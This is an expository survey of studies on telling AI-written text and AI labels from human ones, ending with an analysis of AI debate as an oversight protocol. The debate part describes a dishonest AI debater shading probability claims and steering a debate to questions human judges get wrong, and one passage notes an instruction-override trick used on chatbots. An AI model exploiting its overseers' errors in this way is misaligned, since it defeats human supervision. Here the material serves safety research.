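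A threshold can also make a single percentage misleading. In a two-party Turing test, the interrogator talks to one partner and says whether it is human. *Who are you?* (2026) recounts a test in which interrogators judged GPT-4, with its best prompt, to be human in 49.7% of games and real people to be human in 66%. Together these rates give an advantage of 0.16 and a d′ of about 0.4, although the first alone looks like guessing. In a far larger test, more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot. They were right in 60% of games against bots, which on its own sounds close to chance, and in 68% of games overall. The overall figure averages the results for bots and people, so players must have recognised people more than 68% of the time and taken fewer than 32% of them for bots. Their advantage was therefore above 0.28.

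The simple model assumes that the sources differ by a small shift in every sample, so it doesn't fit a system whose outputs are perfect except for a rare, glaring flaw. A strict threshold loses nothing there, because the flawed outputs are far above it and all the others are far below.

### Failing once and being unable to tell

A rater with a d′ of 1 picks the wrong text in 24% of forced choices, so one wrong choice doesn't show that she can't tell the sources apart. Being unable to tell them apart means having a d′ of exactly 0, which no finite number of trials can establish.

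Philosophers of perception discuss a related puzzle about colour. Someone may be unable to tell each patch in a series from the next, yet easily tell the first from the last. Benj Hellie argued in 2005 that this apparent paradox arises because noise makes our perception of colour inexact. In his view, whether indiscriminability is really non-transitive, as the series suggests, depends on what one means by "indiscriminable".

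In signal detection theory, changes too small to detect one at a time can add up to a detectable difference. Suppose a developer updates a model ten times, and each update shifts a reader's impression by 0.2 standard deviations in the same direction. In a forced choice between neighbouring versions, the reader is correct 56% of the time, and a tester would need about 600 pairs to reliably distinguish this from chance. A tester who used 50 pairs for each update would usually find nothing. But the first and last versions are 2 standard deviations apart, and the reader can choose between them correctly 92% of the time. Being unable to tell each version from the next implies being unable to tell the first from the last only if "can't tell" means an advantage over chance of exactly 0, rather than one too small for the test to detect.

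### Differences that readers overlook

*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why people may fail to identify a text's source. The text may lack the necessary information, in which case nobody could do better, or readers may not use the information that is there.

To separate these, they recruited 3,824 people online and gave each a single forced choice. The person read a short story involving something like irony or deception, followed by two correct answers to a question about it, one from a human and one from GPT-4 or GPT-5. Some participants had to pick out the human's answer and others the AI's. The same models also served as judges. The table gives d′ calculated directly from the choices, which makes it √2 times as large as the d′ for a single text used above:

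| Answers written by | People finding the AI | People finding the human | Same model finding the AI | Same model finding the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

When people were shown a GPT-5 answer and a human answer, they were right roughly 65% of the time when asked to find the AI's and roughly 55% of the time when asked to find the human's. The two tasks are logically the same, because anyone who can find the AI's answer can find the human's by choosing the other one. So even asking people directly about the source can lead us to underestimate what they are able to notice.

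GPT-4 was an extreme case as a judge. It tended to choose the longer answer whether it was asked to find the AI or the human. The longer answer was usually GPT-4's own, so it did better than chance at finding the AI and worse than chance at finding the human. Pooling the two tasks would show almost no sensitivity, even though its choices depended strongly on a real difference between the answers.

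The texts contained enough information for a simple statistical model to identify the source correctly 98% of the time for GPT-4 and 92.5% for GPT-5, using 12 features such as length, typing errors and punctuation. People kept treating longer answers as a sign of AI with GPT-5, though this had only worked for GPT-4. Frequent chatbot users were better at identifying GPT-5's answers, but not the human ones. In the Czech experiment described earlier, frequent users did no better, so the evidence on whether exposure helps is mixed.

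Zhao and colleagues also asked people to explain their choices. When people were looking for GPT-5's answers, the features they mentioned matched the features that predicted their choices no better than chance. They were more accurate on this task than when looking for the human, but worse at saying what had guided them. A complaint usually has to say what is wrong, so a complaint form could miss differences that users detect.

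Because each person made only one judgement, all these conclusions are about the pool.

### Pooled findings that people cannot tell

Haimes, Wenner and colleagues used a human test of this kind to certify a dataset in *Benchmark Inflation* (2024). They wanted to know whether language models score well on public tests partly because the questions have leaked into their training data, so they wrote new questions to match one category of TruthfulQA, a public test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. If the two sets were equivalent, a higher score on the public set would be a sign of leakage.

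In a test of whether people could tell the two sets apart, 23 participants hired online each saw ten labelled questions from each set. Each then did ten rounds of picking the one new question out of three. Together they were right 31.3% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing, so the new set passed. It also passed three statistical tests that used language models. People wrote both sets, so the experiment didn't test whether anyone could recognise AI text.

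The published result gives only the pooled score for all 23 participants. One of them could have been right every time, because the other 22 would then have been right in 28% of rounds, which guessing could easily produce. Even individual scores over ten rounds would not have settled whether anyone could do better than guessing. A score of seven or more would be significant for one person tested alone, but if all 23 were guessing, there would be a 37% chance that at least one would reach it.

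More recent studies often reach a similar conclusion and state it more broadly. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news fragments written by humans or by language models (six models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and three smaller open models). Participants rated each fragment on a scale from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". The average ratings of machine-written and human-written fragments did not differ significantly, and the researchers conclude that humans cannot reliably tell the two apart.

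But about 98% of the fragments were machine-written. If the judgements followed the same proportion, only about 46 concerned human writing, too few to rule out a d′ of 0.3 or so. Loth and colleagues also found that people who said they were familiar with fake news were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.35. This could mean that some individuals have real skill, which the pooled conclusion would obscure, or simply that these people were readier to answer "machine", which was nearly always the right answer.

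Loth and colleagues found evidence that participants had different thresholds. They sorted them into "Skeptics", who gave low trust ratings whatever the source, and "Believers", who gave high ones. Accuracy improved over a person's first 15 to 20 judgements and declined after about 30, when participants increasingly called fragments fake. However, findings about individuals are hard to rely on because the paper's numbers conflict. It reports 1,054 participants who each judged at least five fragments, but that would require at least 5,270 judgements.

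*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such studies, lists one in which eight surgeons could not tell AI-written personal statements from human ones. If one person in ten could tell them apart, a random group of eight would include no one who could 43% of the time. In another study, 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human-written ones, a result described in the review as only slightly better than chance. The lecturers therefore mistook 36% of the human-written texts for AI-written ones, so their average advantage was 0.57 − 0.36 = 0.21, and a guarantee with ε = 0.1 would fail for the average lecturer.

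### Turing tests by interrogator

The title of *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) is also a claim about people in general. It is based on a pooled result, in which interrogators in a two-party test judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time.

For the three-party games described at the start, Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, an earlier account of the experiment, report results separately for 126 students and 158 online workers. Their figures correspond to these signed advantages:

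| Opponent | Students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, slang-using persona | −0.38 | −0.51 |
| Llama 3.1, same persona | 0.09 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1, minimal prompt | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| ELIZA | 0.63 | 0.45 |

When Meta's Llama 3.1 played the persona, interrogators overall took it for the human in 56% of games, which was not significantly different from chance. But the online workers usually misjudged it, while the students were right slightly more than half the time. The gap between the groups is too large to be luck. It may reflect knowledge that students share, such as campus life, although the prompts also differed slightly between the groups.

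Jones and Bergen describe accuracy as "relatively homogeneous among the population" because no trait they measured predicted it in both groups. Four verdicts per interrogator are too few to support this. If people's true accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and some trait had a correlation of 0.5 with it, chance variation in the four verdicts would reduce the observed correlation to about 0.19, barely enough to reach significance in groups of this size. *Inverse Turing Bench*, a 2026 benchmark for automated judges, repeats the finding that background didn't predict accuracy, but it takes its transcripts from the same games, so it isn't independent evidence.

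Interrogators' approach in a game seems to have mattered more than who they were. Small talk was the most common approach, used in 61% of games. Interrogators were most accurate when they said something strange to see how the other side would react, or tried a known trick for making a language model abandon its instructions, such as telling it to ignore everything it had been told. A checker who learns such a trick may do much better than the average checker in a pool that mostly makes small talk.

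Knowing the person a system imitates can also help a rater notice a difference. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), language models imitated one person's messages. Five strangers did not choose the real replies more often than the best imitations, but seven acquaintances chose the real replies most often. The groups are tiny, and the result is again an average for each group, but it shows how testing only strangers could wrongly suggest that a friend would not notice a difference.

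### Readers scored one at a time

The clearest evidence about individuals comes from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025). The researchers collected 150 articles from eight American publications and had a language model write a counterpart to each from its title and subtitle. Readers judged the 300 articles in five batches of 60, half human and half AI, without seeing the titles or receiving feedback. For each article they gave a verdict, a confidence rating from 1 to 5 and a written explanation.

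Five people read the first batch, in which GPT-4o wrote the AI articles. Four either didn't use language models or didn't use them for writing. On average, these four labelled 56.7% of the AI articles as AI, but also 51.7% of the human ones, an advantage of 0.05. Their average confidence was still 4.03 out of 5. The fifth reader, who edited AI-generated text every day, was right about 58 of the 60 articles, an advantage of 0.93. The mean advantage for all five was about 0.23, which isn't representative of any of them.

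Russell and colleagues then looked for more people like the fifth reader. They tested ten editors and writers who often used language models on five difficult articles, and five people passed. Four of those five then judged at least 90% of the first batch correctly. The other six frequent users did not qualify, although the paper's title suggests that frequent use for writing is enough. Russell and colleagues chose the experts partly by their first-batch scores, so the later batches are a fairer test.

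The table gives each expert's signed advantage, counting the answer "AI" as 1. In the third batch, a model had paraphrased GPT-4o's articles. For the fifth, Russell and colleagues paid the experts to list the clues they used and instructed o1-pro, an OpenAI model, to avoid those clues.

| Reader | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, avoiding clues | Accuracy on all 300 |
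|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 95% |
| Expert 2 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 88% |
| Expert 3 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.17 | −0.03 | 79% |
| Expert 4 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 96% |
| Expert 5 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 96% |
| Majority of the five | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 99.7% |

The majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300 articles, which o1-pro had written. Of the automatic detectors that Russell and colleagues tested, only Pangram, a commercial one, came close. The vote worked so well partly because the experts relied on different clues. For example, Expert 1 noticed that models often named people Emily or Sarah, while Expert 5 looked at whether quotations sounded natural.

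The main conclusion is about this majority vote, which hides large differences between the experts. In the last batch, the majority was right about all 60 articles, although Expert 3 missed every AI article and Expert 1 wrongly flagged seven human ones. Expert 3 had come to treat informal language as a sign of a human author, and o1-pro used contractions and slang.

Some of Expert 3's decline came from a stricter threshold. In the fourth batch, Expert 3 flagged five of the 30 AI articles and none of the human ones. With a standard correction for rates of zero, that gives a d′ of about 1.2, down from 2.5 in the first batch. The counts are too small for a precise estimate, but they suggest that Expert 3 could still see some difference but rarely felt sure enough to call an article AI. The fifth batch shows no sign of sensitivity.

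The batches don't reliably test whether skill lasts, because the AI articles changed each time. The human articles are more comparable, since they always came from the same eight publications. Expert 2 wrongly flagged none of them as AI in the first batch, nine in the second and three in each of the others. Expert 1 wrongly flagged three in the first four batches combined and seven in the last. So the experts' thresholds, or the clues they relied on, seem to have changed over the weeks of the study.

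All the models in the study date from 2024, so the scores don't show how well these readers would do with current ones. Even the change from GPT-4o to o1-pro was enough to make one expert unreliable. Expert 3 had an average advantage of 0.91 over the first three batches, which might have seemed enough to certify this reader, but then missed 55 of the next 60 AI articles.

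## Agreement rates as evidence that a model passes for a rater

Developers and researchers increasingly use language models as raters, so they need to know whether a model's labels can replace a person's. People often argue from agreement rates that they can, without testing whether anyone can tell the model from a human rater. They reason that no single rater's labels are the truth, because human raters disagree. On this view, if a model agrees with people about as often as they agree with one another, its disagreements are no worse than theirs, and it is equivalent to a human rater.

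Here P is a model's labels for a set of items, and Q is a human rater's labels for the same items. The distinguisher is anyone who looks at the items and one set of labels and guesses whether the labels came from the model or the rater. Comparing agreement rates is one way to guess. If the rates are equal, this method has little or no advantage, but another method may still have a large one.

### Coding political texts

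Nakamura, Tan and Yean make this argument in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), using data from 14 published political science studies. From each study they took 100 texts and one yes/no question, such as whether a text is about taxes. All three, who are PhD students, labelled the texts without discussing them, and 13 models labelled the same texts from the same written instructions.

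They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. They then split the studies into two halves by how well the human coders agreed:

| Studies | α between coders | α between models and coders | Two random models disagree, coders unanimous | Two random models disagree, coders split |
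|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven more reliable | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 | 7.5% | 25.0% |
| Seven less reliable | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 | 8.5% | 23.9% |

The ranges for α exclude Mistral 7B, the oldest and weakest model. The other models agreed less with the coders when the coders agreed less with each other. The models also disagreed with one another about three times as often on texts the coders disagreed about.

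Nakamura and colleagues conclude that people and models have trouble with the same ambiguities in the texts and instructions. Two further results support this. Five specialists each labelled 20 texts from one of two studies, and they agreed 93% of the time on the texts where the models agreed most, but only 60% where the models agreed least. In another study, clearer instructions raised α between the coders from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached 0.54 or more. The coders wrote the new instructions themselves, which may explain part of their improvement but not the models'.

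This is a good reason not to treat every departure from a human label as the model's mistake, which is Nakamura and colleagues' main lesson. It is weaker evidence that a model's labels look like a person's. Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 crowd workers, who agreed with the coders less than the models did in both halves. By this measure, the models pass for human coders but the human crowd workers do not. The measure reflects how closely a rater's way of applying the instructions matches that of these three coders.

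Matching the human agreement rate also means little when the human raters hardly agree beyond chance. The coders agreed with each other 53% of the time on whether parliamentary speeches use emotive rhetoric (α = −0.02). Someone tossing a fair coin would have agreed with each of them about 50% of the time. The coders had no training or practice round, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more.

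### What equal agreement leaves open

Suppose two people answer yes/no questions and each is independently right 80% of the time. By the earlier formula for inter-rater agreement, they agree 68% of the time. A model that is always right agrees with each of them 80% of the time, so it exceeds the standard of human agreement.

Asking each question twice would distinguish this model from the rater if her errors are independent each time. She then gives the same answer twice only 68% of the time, and all ten pairs of answers to ten questions match only 2% of the time, while the model's pairs always match. A test that outputs 1 when all ten pairs match therefore has an advantage of 0.98. If her errors come from lasting beliefs, she repeats them and this test fails, but someone who knows the right answers can count mistakes instead. She gets ten questions in a row right 11% of the time, while the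 model always does. Real models can vary from run to run, so a developer might be able to hide the difference in consistency by adding noise.

A model can also match the human rate exactly and still be easy to spot. Suppose 20% of the questions are about one topic, and a second model gets all of those wrong and everything else right:

| Compared with one human rater | All questions | The one topic | Other topics |
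|---|---|---|---|
| Another human rater | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Model that is always right | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Model that is wrong about one topic | 68% | 20% | 80% |

Using only questions on which two people agree doesn't help, because a third person and the model that is wrong about one topic would both side with them 76% of the time. But someone who asks three questions about that topic, and knows the answers, will see the model get all three wrong, which a human rater would do less than 1% of the time. The finding that models tend to disagree where people do makes such an extreme case less likely, but an average over texts can't rule out a small topic on which one model is unusually bad.

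A classifier's rate of agreement with human raters doesn't determine its accuracy. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of human labels that are right 90% of the time. A perfect classifier agrees with them on 90% of items, but so does a classifier that repeats all the human mistakes and adds an equal number of its own, which is right only 80% of the time.

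People judge accuracy partly by where the errors fall. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) showed participants 30 sentences from shoppers' descriptions of a laptop or a jacket, each with a label saying which product it described. In three versions of the experiment, 8 of the 30 labels were wrong, so the true accuracy was 73%. Participants estimated it at 66% on average when the errors were on easy sentences, 73% when they were on difficult ones, and 78% when they were on sentences that could describe either product. Within each version, the estimates had a standard deviation of 13 to 15 percentage points, so people who saw the same errors often gave quite different estimates.

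### Hiding a model in a crowd

He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, try to test indistinguishability directly, with what they call a "Statistical Turing Test". Their procedure has four steps:

1. Calculate α for a group of human annotators.
2. Replace one person's labels with the model's and calculate α again. Repeat this for each person in turn.
3. Compare the average of the new values with the original, using many random resamples of the items.
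4. Pass the model if the difference is reliably smaller than a margin, which is based on how much α differs between two groups of people.

They applied it to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on film ratings from MovieLens and on judgements of whether political statements about COVID-19 were true. As a control, they also put random labels in place of each person's:

| Task | Group size | α, people only | α with the model | α with random labels | Margin | Result for the model |
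|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film ratings | 19 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.164 | 0.025 | Pass (p = 0.004) |
| Truth of statements | 43 | 0.098 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.034 | Fail (p = 0.155) |

In the second result, α hardly changed, but the data were too variable to establish equivalence. This doesn't show that the model could be told apart from the human raters. The random labels lowered α by only 0.008, well within the margin, and they also failed the equivalence test because the data were too variable.

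The size of the group explains much of this. If 43 people all label every item, each person belongs to only 42 of the 903 possible pairs, so even a very strange replacement affects less than 5% of the comparisons. He and colleagues show that the effect of one substitution shrinks in proportion to the size of the group. A model can therefore go unnoticed in a large group whether or not it behaves like a person.

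On the political statements, replacing one person with the model changed α by between −2.3% and 2.5%, depending on the person. He and colleagues interpret a small change as a sign that the model resembles the rater it replaced. But by their formula, the change depends mainly on how much the model and the rater each disagree with everyone else, so it can be small even if the two disagree with the group on entirely different items.

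The model also avoided the strong labels "True" and "False" for the political statements and stayed near the middle of the scale. A checker who counted how often each annotator used the ends of the scale might have identified the model, even though α was almost the same with and without its labels.

### Comparing the model with one annotator at a time

The alternative annotator test checks whether researchers would do as well using a model as hiring another person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed it for at least three annotators and about 50 to 100 items.

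The test sets aside one annotator and compares her labels and the model's with those of the remaining annotators. On each item, the label that matches more of theirs wins, and a tie counts as a win for both. The model beats her if its share of wins is significantly higher than hers minus an allowance, which is 10 percentage points for crowd workers and 20 for experts because experts cost more. A model can therefore beat an expert even if it matches the others somewhat less well than she does. The researchers repeat this for each annotator, correct for the number of comparisons, and approve the model if it beats at least half of the annotators.

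Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. In a task about how pairs of words are related, GPT-4o passed by beating exactly four of eight annotators. On images of skin lesions, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat all six annotators and GPT-4o beat none.

Unlike a single average, these results show which annotators a model beats, but a model can beat an annotator without resembling her. An annotator with firm minority views seldom matches the others, so she is especially easy to beat, and a model can do so by consistently giving the answers she rejects.

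Calderon and colleagues also prove that, for tasks with discrete labels, a model that always gives the majority answer gets the best possible score. Such a model would be a useful annotator but would imitate a human annotator poorly. Suppose three people are each independently right 80% of the time. A fourth person like them would match their majority answer on 74% of items, and on 20 items in a row only about 0.2% of the time, while the model would match it every time.

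*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to datasets in which different people label different items. The test repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and checks that disagreement doesn't rise by more than 10%. With a standard prompt that asked models to reason step by step, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. In 49 of the 71, the mixed panels agreed more than the all-human ones did. This extra agreement may be welcome, but it could also make the model distinguishable from a human rater. For studies of human disagreement, Omar and colleagues therefore suggest a stricter version that a model fails if it raises or lowers agreement too much.

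The standard version seems to work well as a test of competence. In a dataset of images with known correct labels, 9 combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average annotator, and 8 of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. But like the earlier methods, the test is unreliable when people barely agree. In simulations, random labels began to pass once human α fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human α is at least 0.2.

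Because the test ignores who gave each label, it compares the model with a typical member of the pool. The results can change when researchers test groups within the pool separately. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all annotators. When they required a pass in each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race, only Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, passed. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. Omar and colleagues see this as a misalignment that pooling had hidden, although a failure could also mean that the group's labels were too few or too noisy to establish a pass. Testing each group separately still averages over the people within it.

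### Counting how many raters a model is worth

Resnick and colleagues measure a classifier's performance by its *rater equivalence*, the size of the human panel whose combined labels would predict another rater's label as well as the classifier does.

To find how many human raters it takes to predict another rater's label as well as a classifier does, researchers hold out one human label for each item and predict it from some of the remaining labels. Suppose three raters answer "yes, yes, no". If a fourth rater said "yes" on 90% of the other items with those three answers, the panel's prediction is a 90% chance of "yes". The researchers score these predictions for panels of one, two, three and more people, score the classifier on the same held-out labels, and find the panel size at which the two scores are equal.

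A majority vote hides the minority's labels, so scoring a classifier against the vote instead of one person's label can make the classifier look better than it is. If 60% of people would label any given comment offensive, a classifier that always answers "offensive" agrees with a random person 60% of the time, but its agreement with the majority vote approaches 100% as more people vote.

The results for three existing systems varied widely. A classifier of personal attacks in Wikipedia comments was equivalent to 4.24 raters before the researchers recalibrated its probabilities and 7.63 after. The margin of error is wide because an extra rater adds little information to a panel that large. Reddit's vote counts were about as good as a panel of 2.39 people at predicting which of two images people would prefer. A classifier of the credibility of news events was equivalent to only 0.48 raters,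 so asking one person about half the events would have been slightly more informative.

A high rater equivalence shows that a classifier is useful, but hardly shows that it would pass for one person, since no single annotator is as informative as seven. Even a value of 1 would mean only that the classifier's output and one person's label are equally good predictors. The method also treats the labels for an item as anonymous draws from one pool, so the value of 7.63 measures how well the classifier predicts a randomly chosen rater's label. For someone with unusual views about what counts as an attack, the classifier might be less informative than the opinion of one like-minded friend. Resnick and colleagues suggest calculating separate values for groups that may judge differently.

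### Scoring against settled answers

These methods all use the labels people gave, including their slips. The *disagreement deconvolution*, which Gordon and co-authors proposed in 2021, tries to remove the slips first. Papenmeier and colleagues write that it compares a classifier with each annotator's "primary label", which is roughly a settled answer, and can adjust any standard performance measure this way. According to Resnick and colleagues, the method estimates these labels by breaking down the table of ratings into underlying patterns for raters and items, which can also fill in missing ratings.

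A made-up example shows how much the choice of standard matters. Suppose that on every item, 70% of people have a settled answer of 1 and 30% have a settled answer of 0, and that everyone has a flip rate of 0.2. A classifier that always answers 1 would get these scores:

| Compared with | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of a large panel | 100% |
| Labels that individuals recorded | 62% |
| Individuals' settled answers | 70% |

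Removing the raters' slips raises the score from 62% to 70%. No classifier that gives everyone the same answer could score above 70%, because the remaining 30% is real disagreement.

The method comes closer than the others to measuring what a particular person would think of a classifier's answers, but a single adjusted score is still an average. The score could be 70% even if a minority of people would reject every answer. Because the method estimates each person's settled answers, researchers could report a separate score for each person. But if a person has rated few items, the estimates would depend heavily on people with similar ratings, so they would be least reliable for someone whose judgement is unlike anyone else's.

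## Human judges as random oracles in debate protocols

Some outputs, such as a long contract or a large software change, are too long or too technical for a rater to judge as a whole. *Debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, is a way to supervise AI systems on such tasks. Two models argue for opposite answers and narrow their disagreement to one small step, such as whether a particular clause of the contract is ambiguous. A human judges that step, which decides which model wins. If exposing a flaw is easier than hiding one, training models to win debates should also train them to answer correctly.

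Theorists usually treat the human in a debate as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions. In the simplest version, the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) also studies an oracle that returns an independent random bit for each query. Each question z has a fixed probability of getting the answer 1, so asking it again is like tossing the same biased coin again. This oracle is the averaged evaluator if every query goes to a new, randomly chosen rater.

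### The protocol

A procedure M has T steps, some of which call for human judgement. Because people's answers vary, M's output varies too. The correct answer to the task is "yes" if M would output yes more than two thirds of the time, and "no" if it would do so less than one third of the time. One model, the proposer, claims that the answer is yes, and the other, the challenger, disputes it.

The models go through M one step at a time:

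1. The proposer states a probability p̂ that the result of this step is 1, given the results so far.
2. Each model supplies a random number between 0 and 1, without seeing the other's. Adding the two and dropping the whole part gives a number that is uniformly random if at least one model chose honestly.
3. The result of the step is 1 if this number is at most p̂, and 0 otherwise.
4. The challenger may stop the debate, and should do so if p̂ is wrong.

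If the challenger stops the debate, a simple program called the verifier puts the disputed question to human raters r times. The proposer loses if the share of 1s differs from p̂ by 1/(4d) or more, and wins otherwise. If the challenger never objects, the result of the last step is the verdict. The two constants are

d = 150K, rounded up, and r = 192 × d² × ln 100

where K measures how sensitive M is to human answers. For K = 1, d is 150 and r is 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million answers to a single question. The tolerance 1/(4d) is 1/600, so if the proposer claims 75%, the share of 1s has to fall between about 74.8% and 75.2%.

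Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose these numbers to make a proof work, and nobody would run the protocol with them. A version that they checked with the proof assistant Lean uses different constants. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent answers, about 950,000 answers are enough to estimate a share to within 1/600 with 99% confidence. About 1,060 are enough to estimate it to within 5 percentage points at the same confidence.

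Only the verifier needs real raters. The two models instead predict what people would say from what they have already learned. After training, nobody consults raters, and users trust the proposer's output unless the challenger objects.

### How sensitive the procedure can be

A dishonest proposer could misstate every probability by slightly less than the tolerance. No single check would catch this, but over thousands of steps the small errors might change the verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule this out with a condition on M. Let O be the human oracle and O′ any other oracle. M is *K-Lipschitz* at O if, for every O′,

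largest change in Pr[M says yes] < K × largest change in Pr[the oracle answers 1]

The first maximum is over the inputs to M, and the second is over the queries M could make. Shifting every claim by 1/(4d) amounts to replacing O with a slightly different oracle. Since d is at least 150K, this changes the probability that M accepts by less than K × 1/(600K) = 1/600.

The value of K depends on how M combines the answers. Suppose M asks 100 questions and outputs yes only if every answer is yes, and that people are certain to say yes to each one. If the chance of a yes to each question falls to 99%, M's chance of outputting yes falls from 100% to about 37%. Smaller changes in the oracle change M's result by nearly 100 times as much, so K has to be 100. Now suppose M asks 101 questions and follows the majority, and that people say yes to each with probability 75%. A small change in that probability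 hardly matters, because the majority is still almost certain to be yes. Even the most damaging change in the oracle changes M's result by only about three times as much, so K = 3 is enough.

For any K-Lipschitz procedure, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove three things:

- *Completeness.* If the correct answer is yes, an honest proposer wins with probability at least 3/5, even against a challenger with unlimited computing power.
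- *Soundness.* If the correct answer is no, an honest challenger keeps any proposer's chance of winning to at most 2/5.
- *Cost.* The number of human answers grows in proportion to K² and doesn't depend on the number of steps.

The honest side's 3/5 chance of winning is modest, partly because M itself may output yes only slightly more than two thirds of the time. Taking the majority verdict of about 65 independent debates would raise that chance to 95%.

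Debate saves human effort only when K grows more slowly than the square root of T. The procedure that requires 100 unanimous answers does not meet this condition, and asking people all 100 questions would take far less effort. With the published constants, even a procedure with K = 3 needs about 180 million answers per challenge, so debate saves effort only if running M directly would take more. The theorem is important because this number stays the same however long M becomes.

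### What the raters decide

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the protocol with a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher plans to collect the published studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws and analyse the rest. Deciding whether a study has a clear flaw requires human judgement. Suppose the proposer leaves out a study and claims that a rater would see a flaw in it with probability 3/4. If the challenger objects, the verifier asks raters about the study. The proposer wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4, and loses otherwise.

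So the proposer has to be right about how often raters see a flaw, even if the study is sound. For example, three quarters of the raters might misread a table, while the rest include two statisticians who understood it. The proposer would still win, because the verifier receives a single bit from each rater and no explanation. The same claim would lose if the verifier drew its raters only from statisticians, of whom 10% saw a flaw. The choice of pool therefore helps determine which claims count as honest.

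The Lipschitz condition also limits how much the procedure's result can differ for one particular person. If her probability of answering 1 is within γ of the pool's on every question, then having her answer all of M's questions would change the probability that M outputs yes by less than Kγ. For K = 3 and γ = 0.02, the limit is 0.06. But a rater who is sure of her answer differs from a pool split 75–25 by at least 0.25, which raises the limit to at least 0.75, too loose to be useful. The theorem therefore guarantees a dissenting rater a result close to the one her own answers would give only if she disagrees with the pool slightly, or if M is very insensitive to individual answers.

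### Errors that repetition cannot remove

If most people misunderstand a question, asking 20 million of them gives a very precise estimate of how common the misunderstanding is but doesn't correct it. In their conclusion, Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when the oracle is wrong on some questions.

One way to study noisy human judges is to model their judgement as a function H that maps each question to a probability distribution over answers. Repeating a question enough times overcomes the randomness in H. Systematic errors are much harder to overcome, because this requires finding other questions that avoid the error. A more practical approach is to assume that people are systematically wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, though nobody knows which ones.

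The rules of debate can account for this assumption by letting the challenger rewrite the human answers to a set of questions of its choice, as long as the set makes up at most a fraction ε of μ. If both models have unlimited computing power, the proposer can then win exactly when it has an argument that survives any errors of that size. An argument that depends on one human answer would usually fail, whereas one with several independent lines of support might survive. It is less clear what happens when the models have limited computing power.

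The set of rewritten questions may be far too large to list, so the verifier can save a copy of the challenger at the start and ask it, one question at a time, whether it would reject the human answer. The verifier restores the copy to its saved state before each question so that its replies can't depend on earlier exchanges. The verifier can also draw questions from μ to check that the copy doesn't reject the human answer too often.

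#### Which questions count

The value of ε depends on the choice of μ, which could be the *natural distribution* of questions that people normally face, or the *induced distribution* of questions that trained debaters put to people at the end of a debate. These may be very different, because a debater gains by steering towards questions that people get wrong.

A low human error rate on ordinary questions doesn't make a debate safe. Suppose people are wrong about 1% of these questions, and a debate could end on any of 500 of them. If the errors fall at random, there is a 99% chance that people are wrong about at least one of the 500. A dishonest debater who can find such a question and steer the debate to it raises the error rate to 100%.

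Giving the challenger a matching allowance on the natural distribution causes the opposite problem. If there are a million natural questions, a 1% allowance lets the challenger rewrite 10,000 answers. These can include all 500 answers relevant to this debate, so the proposer couldn't establish even a true claim. If the allowance were measured on those 500 questions alone, the challenger could rewrite only five answers. Developers may not know the natural distribution, but they can observe the induced one by running the trained debaters and recording where the debates end.

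Many of the questions in a debate have no known right answer to compare with people's answers, so ε can't be measured directly. A developer could estimate it by giving a sample of the questions on which trained debates end to teams of experts with more time, who cost more but can sometimes give better answers. If ordinary raters matched the experts on 300 randomly chosen questions out of 300, the developer could be 95% confident that the two groups differ on no more than about 1% of such questions. But the experts may share the raters' errors, and the developer would have to repeat the test after further training, because the questions would change.

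Another possible reply is to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. This makes debate about as cautious as it can be while the system still makes progress, but it doesn't show that people's error rate is below the chosen ε.

#### Training against a judge's mistakes

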